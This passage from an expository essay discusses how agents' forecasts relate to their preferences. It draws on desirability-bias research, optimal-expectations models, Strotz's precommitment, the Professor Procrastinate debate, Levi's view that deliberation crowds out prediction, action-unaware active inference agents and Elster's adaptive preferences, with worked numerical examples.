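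The rats had no opportunity to learn a new value for the lever. They already knew that a salty taste followed it, and their new bodily state made that taste desirable. Their behaviour is hard to explain if a cue's value comes only from the rewards that have followed it, since every earlier experience with this lever had been unpleasant. It is also hard to explain with an agent that learns its preferences by counting what it usually meets, like the one Sajid and colleagues simulated, because an injection would not suddenly change that agent's preferences.

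Robinson and Berridge model the change by adding a term, log κ, to a cue's learned value. In the animal's usual state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. With invented figures, if the salt lever's learned value is −2 and a lack of salt raises log κ to 5, the lever's value immediately becomes 3. If κ raised the value of every cue, the sugar lever would also have become more attractive, so κ has to depend on whether the cue signals something the body now needs.

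The experiment does not show that rats always revise their preferences at once. Robinson and Berridge point out that, in earlier studies, rats newly deprived of salt did not perform actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted it while deprived. An animal can apparently be drawn to a cue for salt before it has learned that salt is worth working for. Nibbling a metal lever is also weaker evidence of a preference than choosing between plans.

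### Do wishes change forecasts?

If forecasts and preferences are separate, wanting an outcome should not by itself make it seem more likely. Psychologists call it *desirability bias* when it does. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the evidence for this bias in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and found it surprisingly limited, with mixed results from studies that tested for it directly.

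People's expectations correlate with their preferences. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. In later presidential elections, the correlation between people's voting intentions and their predictions ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. In a study of more than 1,000 football fans, 93% expected their own team to win.

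These figures do not show that wishes cause forecasts. Someone who hears mostly good things about a candidate may come both to support him and to expect him to win. People may also support a candidate because they expect him to win. Even a clearly overoptimistic forecast may have nothing to do with wishes. For example, a person may underestimate her risk of a disease because no one has told her what causes it.

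Krizan and Windschitl therefore included only studies that varied how desirable an outcome was and asked people to predict it, judge its probability or bet on it. They also required that participants had no control over the outcome, because desire can change what people do and therefore what they should expect. A runner who badly wants to win may train harder, which is a good reason to raise her forecast. The commuter's preference for punctuality legitimately affected her overall forecast in the same way.

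An experiment could test for wishful thinking by telling some people they will win money if a marked card comes up, telling others they will lose money, and asking everyone how likely the card is. Wishful thinking may be weaker here than in other kinds of judgement, because people know they will soon see the card, whereas they can often keep a flattering opinion of their own character without testing it. Someone who hopes to win also has a reason to keep her expectations low, since she will then be less disappointed if she doesn't win.

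What an answer shows also depends on the form of the question. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, report that desirability affects judgements of probability differently from predictions that an outcome will or will not happen. This may be because a yes-or-no prediction can force a guess. Suppose exactly half the cards in a deck are marked. A person asked for the probability of drawing a marked card can say 0.5, but a person asked to predict whether one will come up has no better reason to say no than yes, so she may say what she hopes. Her answer would then reveal her preference without showing that it had changed what she expected.

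Paid forecasts can mislead researchers in the same way as the wife's report about her husband. A scoring rule encourages a football fan to overstate the probability that her team will win if she would enjoy the money more after a win, and to understate it if she would value the money more as consolation for a defeat. Tsakas argues that researchers need to separate such measurement errors from real distortions of belief before they can estimate how overconfidence affects behaviour.

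### Good news and bad news

Wishes might also affect how people learn. In a 2011 experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of misfortunes such as serious illnesses. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for people like them, and they later estimated their own risk again. They changed their estimates more when the average was below their first estimate than when it was above it. Sharot and colleagues took this as evidence that people learn more from good news than from bad.

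Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern was a statistical artefact. One problem is that a person's own risk can differ from the average. Suppose two people learn that the average risk of an illness is 30%. One had put her own risk at 40% because she thought that was the average, so she lowers it to 30%. The other already thought the average was 30% but had put his own risk at 20% because he has never smoked. He has learned nothing new, so he keeps his estimate. The experiment would record a ten-point response to good news and no response to bad news, although both people reasoned correctly.

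A smoker who put his own risk at 40% because he knew the average was 30% would produce the opposite error. In a large group the errors might cancel out, but only if people who think their risk is unusually low are no more common than people who think it is unusually high. Shah and colleagues simulated unbiased agents that still appeared optimistic. They also ran five experiments, analysed the results in several ways, and found no evidence of optimistic updating.

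Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the simulations used unsuitable settings and that the experiments had confounds of their own. After correcting for these, they found an optimistic bias for pleasant events as well. They also reported that people's updates were closer to the Bayesian answer after good news than after bad. Comparing updates with a Bayesian standard is a better test than comparing the sizes of the updates, but researchers must know what each person thought the average risk was and why they thought their own risk was different.

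In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues tried the task with events that people considered neither good nor bad, and the asymmetry still appeared. Wishes could not have caused that asymmetry, so the original task is a poor way to measure them. Some people may still learn more readily from good news, but a convincing study would have to find a larger asymmetry for good or bad events than for neutral ones.

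### When a little optimism pays

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker explained in 2005 why an agent might benefit from a biased forecast. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so an optimistic forecast can make them happier before the outcome arrives, although they will also make worse decisions. An optimistic prior is supposed to help bring the outcome about, but the optimism Brunnermeier and Parker describe can benefit people just by being pleasant.

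In a simplified version of their model, p is the true probability of a good outcome and q is the agent's forecast. The agent takes the action a_q that would be best if q were correct. Her total well-being is

W(q) = λ × E_q[U(a_q)] + E_p[U(a_q)]

The first average uses her own forecast and represents what she looks forward to, while the second uses the true probabilities and represents what she will get on average. The weight λ is how much anticipation counts relative to the outcome itself.

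Suppose a woman has a 0.5 chance of getting a job that is worth 20 to her. While she waits, she decides what share of her savings to spend on moving house. She would like to have spent all of it if she gets the job and none if she does not, and a wrong decision costs her 10 times the square of the error. Her best choice is to spend a share equal to her forecast, so if she thinks she has a 0.6 chance, she spends 60%. With λ at 0.1, the results are:

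| Forecast of getting the job | Value of anticipation | True expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.50 | 8.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 7.40 | 8.36 |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 7.10 | 8.29 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |

The best forecast is about 0.61. Raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.21 in anticipation and loses only 0.10 through the worse decision, because a decision close to the best one is nearly as good. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about the same anticipation but loses 0.30. In general, when an agent can adjust her action by small amounts, the gain from a little optimism is proportional to the error in her forecast, while the loss grows with the square of that error.

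The model implies that she would be certain of success if no decision depended on her forecast, since she could enjoy the anticipation without making a worse decision. This seems too strong, and it leaves out disappointment, which Krizan and Windschitl think may make people less optimistic. If losing hurts more after a confident forecast, the best forecast could be accurate or even pessimistic. The model also cannot describe a deliberate choice of belief, because a woman who knew her real chance was 0.5 could not simply decide to forecast 0.61. Evolution or some unconscious process would have to produce the bias.

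An observer who sees her spend 61% of her savings cannot be sure she is optimistic. She would spend the same amount with an accurate forecast of 0.5 if spending too little bothered her about 1.6 times as much as spending too much. He could ask what she would spend if she knew her chance was exactly one half. She should say 50% if optimism explains her spending, but still 61% if the reason is her dislike of spending too little.

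## What can an agent do when it expects an outcome it does not prefer?

An agent that expects an outcome it does not prefer can look for a better plan, or prepare for the outcome if no plan is likely to prevent it. If it has a good plan but expects not to carry it out, it can bind itself to that plan or choose one it will follow. It can also come to want something else. Most of these responses depend on the agent keeping its forecast accurate, even when the forecast is unwelcome.

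### When the best plan still looks bad

An agent's overall forecast can be unfavorable partly because the agent might choose a poor plan. When the commuter left the stalled train for the bus, her overall probability of being late fell from 0.7 to 0.6. She can lower it further only by finding another plan.

Suppose she could get off at the next stop and take a taxi, which would give her a 0.9 chance of being on time. Being on time is worth 10 to her, and she counts the fare as a loss of 3. She could also message her colleagues and ask them to discuss her item last. Being late would then be worth 4 instead of 0, but she counts the embarrassment of sending the message as a loss of 0.5.

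| Plan | Chance of being on time | Expected utility without a message | Expected utility with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the bus | 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Take the taxi | 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

The taxi without a message is slightly better than the bus with one. If there are no taxis, no plan gives her more than a 0.4 chance of being on time, but she can still send the message. Doing so raises her expected utility from 4 to 5.9, although she is just as likely to be late.

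The message is worth sending when the probability of being late is above 0.125, since 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. If wishful thinking on the bus led her to estimate that probability at 0.1, she would neither send the message nor look for a taxi, and her true expected utility would stay at 4. An agent can therefore gain from forecasting its prospects accurately even when it cannot improve them.

### Planning for one's own lapses

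Sometimes the agent has a good plan but expects to abandon it. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) showed how this can happen to someone who forecasts events correctly and whose tastes do not change unexpectedly. It happens because people give less weight to costs and benefits that are further in the future, and the weights change as the dates approach.

Suppose a professor is considering writing a book review. The effort of writing it has a utility of −7 for him, and the benefit, which comes a week later, has a utility of 10. He gives utility a weight of 1 in the present week, 0.6 next week and 0.5 the week after.

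| When he considers writing | Effort | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week in advance | −7 × 0.6 = −4.2 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 0.8 |
| In the week itself | −7 × 1 = −7 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | −1 |

A week in advance, the professor wants to write the review next week, but when the time comes he would rather not. Strotz proved that a person can rule out such conflicts in general only by discounting at a constant rate, so that each week of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, for example, the totals would be 0.8 and 1, and he would write the review as planned.

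Later economists call a planner *naive* if he assumes he will follow through and *sophisticated* if he forecasts his own later choices. A naive planner may plan to start saving next month, then make the same plan again when next month arrives. Strotz calls such a person a "spendthrift".

One of a sophisticated planner's two strategies is *precommitment*, removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. If the professor arranges to lose 2 unless he writes the review next week, he will write it, because a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 2. Strotz's examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. The woman who takes less cash on a night out because she expects to drink too much is also precommitting.

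Strotz calls the other strategy *consistent planning*. The professor sets aside any plan that he would later abandon and chooses the best of the rest. If he can't arrange a penalty, he has to rule out agreeing now and writing next week, so he should compare declining with agreeing and not writing.

According to Strotz, people don't use precommitment more because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes it valuable to keep options open. For instance, the professor might fall ill next week and incur the penalty without writing the review. Seen from today, the penalty would be a loss of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, while writing the review would be a gain of 0.8. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of illness is below 0.4.

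Precommitment also favours the agent's current preferences over its later ones, and this isn't obviously right. Strotz compares a person at different times to brothers who inherit control of an estate's income in turn, the eldest first, each holding it until he dies. Each can try to bind his successors, but an outsider has no clear reason to side with any one of them. Strotz tentatively suggests that people judge best when the dates they are comparing are all some way off, so he would let them bind themselves as long as the arrangement did not begin for a couple of years.

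The theory is easier to apply to oneself than to other people. Strotz thought that a failure to plan consistently helped explain why poorer Americans spent heavily just after payday. The writers he cites on this spending attributed it to anxiety about low and irregular incomes, and we cannot tell from the spending alone who was right.

### Professor Procrastinate

Professor Procrastinate is a stock character who can carry out a good plan to write a review but won't, and he expects that he won't. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019) discusses a version in which he is the best person to review a certain book. The best outcome is that he accepts the invitation and writes the review. The worst is that he accepts but keeps putting it off, so no one reviews the book.

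Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth 0, and declining is worth 5 because the editor will find someone else. Based on his record, Procrastinate thinks there is an 80% chance that he would not write the review if he accepted. Accepting is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 on average, so he should decline. Accepting would be better only if his chance of writing the review were above 50%. If promising a draft to a colleague would raise that chance to 70%, accepting would be worth 7, and he should make the promise and accept if making the promise reduces that value by less than 2.

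This treats his future conduct like the weather, as something to forecast. Some philosophers object that he can simply write the review, and that his obligations should not depend on whether he will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main positions, usually stated for a case in which he definitely would not write:

- According to *actualism*, he ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best. Since he would not write the review if he accepted, he ought to decline.
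- According to *possibilism*, he ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of actions he can perform over his life. Since he can accept and write, he ought to accept.

A possibilist can agree that Procrastinate will almost certainly not write the review, so he need not be a naive planner. He denies only that this prediction changes what Procrastinate ought to do.

The best argument for possibilism is that a person should not escape an obligation by being disposed to neglect it. On the actualist view, the more unreliable Procrastinate is, the less anyone can require of him. Possibilism also keeps the attractive rule that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write, he ought to accept.

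The main objection to possibilism is that acting on the obligation it imposes can lead to the worst result. In the original version of the case, published by Holly Smith in 1978, the professor agrees to comment on a student's paper before a job talk but fails to do so, and the student gets no job offer. Possibilism requires the professor to agree no matter how much harm would follow. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he will not write the comments.

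Possibilists say something similar about advice. A friend who knows Procrastinate's habits should tell him to decline, but this does not show that he is obligated to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone instructing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If the child ought to turn right, it may be best to tell him to turn left. These replies protect possibilism, but they also mean that possibilists and actualists would often give Procrastinate the same advice.

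Actualism is most persuasive when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard describes a woman who is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board. It seems foolish for her to buy it merely because she could use it.

However, a simple form of actualism gives Procrastinate two obligations he can't fulfil together. He ought to decline, because accepting would turn out worse. He also ought to accept and write, because doing both would turn out better than any alternative. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, accept both claims. As *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains, they think the options to compare depend on the act one is asking about.

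Their defence, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, is that Procrastinate can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would no longer be obliged to decline. This removes the contradiction, but it does little to help him decide how to answer the editor.

Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman, later offered a test that is more useful for a planner. A future act is within an agent's ability now only if he would perform it if he wanted to now. If a firm decision today would get the review written, Procrastinate can choose the plan of accepting and writing. If he would put the review off whatever he decided today, he has to forecast his failure like anything else outside his present control. A promise or a penalty helps because it can make the later act depend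 on today's decision.

### Can an agent forecast the choice it is making?

Even Levi allows an agent to forecast a choice it will make later, as Procrastinate does. The dispute is about forecasts of a choice the agent is making now. Spohn argued against such forecasts on the grounds that betting on one's own action gives one a reason to perform it. Levi also argues from bets, but his reasoning is different.

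Suppose the commuter is choosing between the bus, with an expected utility of 6, and walking, with an expected utility of 3. Someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she takes the bus and costs 9. She now has four options:

| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 6 + 10 − 9 = 7 | 6 |
| Walk | 3 − 9 = −6 | 3 |

Her best option is to accept the bet and take the bus. The same is true at any price below 10. In Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, the argument continues as follows:

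1. She would pay up to 10 for a bet that pays 10. If her betting rate measures her probability, she is certain that she will take the bus.
2. A person who is certain that she won't do something cannot regard it as an option. Walking is therefore not an option for her.
3. The same reasoning removes every option that is worse than the best. Principles of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out.

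To avoid this conclusion, Levi denies that she should have a probability for taking the bus while she is deciding.

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't make someone willing to do either alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, if the commuter thinks there is a 10% chance that she will walk after all, a bet costing 9.50 loses her 0.50 on average. Her betting rate is then 0.9, and walking remains an option.

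Levi answers that this changes the example. If she controls both the bet and the journey, she has no reason to doubt that she will carry out the combination she chooses. If she can decide only about the bet, she is predicting her journey rather than deliberating about it. Levi thinks a probability for her present choice would be useless because she could not use it to work out which option is better, but he does not think it would be incoherent for her to have one.

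This claim is more plausible than the one his opponents usually attack. The commuter compares taking the bus with walking by asking what would happen if she did each. How likely she thinks she is to take the bus doesn't affect either calculation, at least if she uses Savage's method.

It is hard for an agent to avoid having a probability for her own choice. Rabinowicz points out that if she has probabilities for results given her actions, and for her actions given the results, these can together determine the probabilities of the actions. Suppose a commuter thinks she has a 0.6 chance of being on time if she takes the bus and 0.3 if she walks. She also thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she took the bus if she is on time, and 0.53 if she is late. The only probability of taking the bus that fits all four figures is about 0.67. To have no probability for her choice, she would have to give up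 at least one of them.

Rabinowicz also asks what happens to evidence the agent already has. On Monday she might use her past behaviour to forecast whether she will take the bus on Friday. On Friday morning she still has that evidence and remembers the forecast, so it seems odd that starting to deliberate should make the forecast disappear. Someone who agrees with Levi could say that she keeps the forecast as an observer of herself but sets it aside when she decides. That seems a reasonable description of what people do, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that people can have such forecasts.

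In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek argues that if deliberation removed the probabilities people assign to their own possible actions, rational people would have gaps in their beliefs every time they made a decision. These gaps would cause trouble for basic parts of probability theory, including the usual definition of conditional probability and the rule for updating on evidence.

In a 2002 reply to Levi, the philosopher James Joyce argued that beliefs about one's own choice help to explain how a decision leads to an action, though they do not show which act is best. On his view, these beliefs are also self-fulfilling. As the commuter becomes convinced that she will take the bus, her conviction helps to make her take it, so she need not base that conviction on how often she has taken the bus before.

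Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that this makes Joyce an ally of Levi's. When asked whether she will take the bus, the commuter normally answers by considering whether to take it. Her answer reports a decision, whereas a forecast would be based on evidence about her habits. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) criticises Hájek for overlooking the most plausible version of Levi's view and the puzzle behind it, which is how someone deliberating can take account of evidence about what she is likely to do.

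The dispute is therefore partly about the word "prediction". Procrastinate can predict whether he will accept the invitation, and a colleague may find that prediction useful. But predicting that he will decline does not give him a reason to decline. His forecast that he would not write the review can give him one, because it is about what would happen if he accepted.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's action, even with full information about the agent and her situation, and even if she does not choose at random. Prediction could fail, for example, if a forecaster had to announce a definite prediction to someone determined to do the opposite. But that is a special case, and it gives no reason to think that Procrastinate's habits are hard to predict.

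### One distribution for forecasting and choosing

Active inference seems to conflict with Levi's warning. In the earlier example, the commuter's plan probabilities were 0.67 for the bus and 0.33 for walking. The theory uses these numbers both to predict her action and to choose it.

The calculation avoids part of Levi's objection because it scores each plan before it assigns the probabilities, so the 0.67 does not improve the bus's score. But 0.67 may be a poor forecast. If the agent always takes the most probable action, as in Da Costa and colleagues' account, she is certain to take the bus, so 0.67 is too low. If she instead picks a plan at random using the probabilities, 0.67 is accurate, but she takes the worse plan a third of the time.

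Some active inference agents also need to forecast their own behaviour because they don't know which actions they have taken. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (Torresan et al., 2025) compares two designs. An *action-aware* agent keeps a record of its past actions, so it only has to compare possible next actions. An *action-unaware* agent has no such record. Each of its plans covers a whole episode, including the part already over, and it has to infer from its observations which plan it has probably been following.

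The agent adds each plan's free energy F, which is lower if the plan explains what the agent has observed, to the plan's expected free energy G. A softmax then turns these totals into a probability for each plan.

For example, suppose the commuter has set off without keeping track of her route, and her surroundings look more like the way to work on foot than the way to the bus stop. With an invented F of 2.0 for the bus and 0.5 for walking, and the same values of G as before, the results are:

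| Plan | F | G | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 2.0 | 0.311 | 2.311 | 0.31 |
| Walk | 0.5 | 1.033 | 1.533 | 0.69 |

Her probability of walking has risen from 0.33 to 0.69, although walking has not become more attractive. The increase is sensible if she really has left the bus stop behind, since the plan to take the bus includes going there. But if the evidence misleads her, she may continue a plan she doesn't prefer because she thinks she has already started it. In this design, evidence about the agent's own behaviour directly affects its choice, which Levi says should not happen.

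Torresan and colleagues tested ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents in a T-shaped maze. Each agent had to learn what its actions did, and had three moves to reach the left arm, which made 64 possible plans. The action-aware agents all succeeded from episode 33, apart from a few later drops in performance. The action-unaware agents all succeeded from episode 36, but made somewhat more mistakes overall.

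In the three-by-three grid that the researchers also used to study preferences, both kinds of agent learned the task, got worse for a while and then partly recovered. The action-unaware agents had the largest drops in performance.

The researchers conclude that action-unaware agents can match action-aware ones despite a severe disadvantage. That disadvantage was probably small once the agents had learned how movement worked. They could see which square they were on and each action had only one result, so an agent that saw itself move one square to the right could tell what it had done. The experiments do not show how well action-unaware agents would perform if they were unsure where they had been. These agents also need much more computation, because they must estimate their past separately for every plan. In the grid, they needed up to 256 sets of estimates, while an action-aware agent needed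 one.

### Coming to want something else

An agent can also change its preference to match the outcome it expects. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form in response to what is available to them.

Elster separates a change in preference from a change in belief. A man who fails to get a promotion may decide that his superiors fear his ability, which is a belief about why he failed. He may instead decide that the top job is not worth having, which changes what he wants. The fable of the fox and the grapes could describe either kind of change. The fox may now believe that the grapes would taste bad, in which case he has changed a forecast without any evidence, or he may still think they are sweet but no longer like sweet things, in which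 case he has changed a preference.

For Elster, whether such a change is irrational depends on how it comes about. In the sour grapes case, frustration at not being able to have something makes a person value it less, without her intending or noticing it. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as the Stoics recommended. The man who missed the promotion might, for example, arrange his life to enjoy the free time a less demanding job gives him. He would then be learning to value what he has, whereas sour grapes usually makes the unavailable option seem worse.

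Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning, and one sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the option becomes available again. If a woman stops wanting to live abroad when she is refused a visa, and wants to again as soon as the rules change, she had probably adapted her preference to her opportunities. If she had instead lived abroad for a year and disliked it, a change in the visa rules would not make her want to go back. The test is imperfect, because a sensible person may deliberately stop thinking about a life she can't have and reconsider it when she can.

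Adaptation can make the commuter seem better off without changing what is likely to happen to her. On the bus, her expected utility is 4. If she persuades herself that being late is nearly as good as being on time, and gives it a value of 8, her expected utility becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8. This does not show that she is better off, because 4 and 8.8 come from different utility functions.

Adapting her preference can, however, change what she does. With her new preference, the taxi is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 − 3 = 6.8, so she stays on the bus. By her original standard, she has given up a plan worth 6 for one worth 4. If there were no taxi and no message to send, the change would lose her nothing by that standard and might spare her some distress. Adapting is therefore safer when no plan could help than when the agent has failed to find one. Even then, it may make her less alert to new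 opportunities. In the extreme case, she would resemble the simulated agents that came to prefer obstacles because they kept meeting them.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss adaptive preferences, many of which are rational and worth pursuing. He proposes to identify these by whether the person herself endorses the preference. For example, a runner who injures her knee might take up swimming because she has no alternative, and come to love it. She may never have set out to change her tastes, and she might go back to running if her knee healed. But if she reflects on how she came to prefer swimming and is still glad that she does, it is hard to see why she should distrust the preference. Most people's tastes depend partly on what was available where they grew up.

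Endorsement is less reassuring when the same circumstances have also shaped the person's judgement. A woman who was never allowed to study may say, after careful thought, that she does not want an education, because everyone she knows has taught her that it is wrong for her to want one. Her preference seems to pass Bruckner's test, though Elster's question about its cause gives a reason to doubt it. But the cause alone can't show whether that doubt is justified, since a lack of alternatives also led the runner to swimming. It would help to know whether the woman would still hold her view if she had a real chance to study and knew what it was like.
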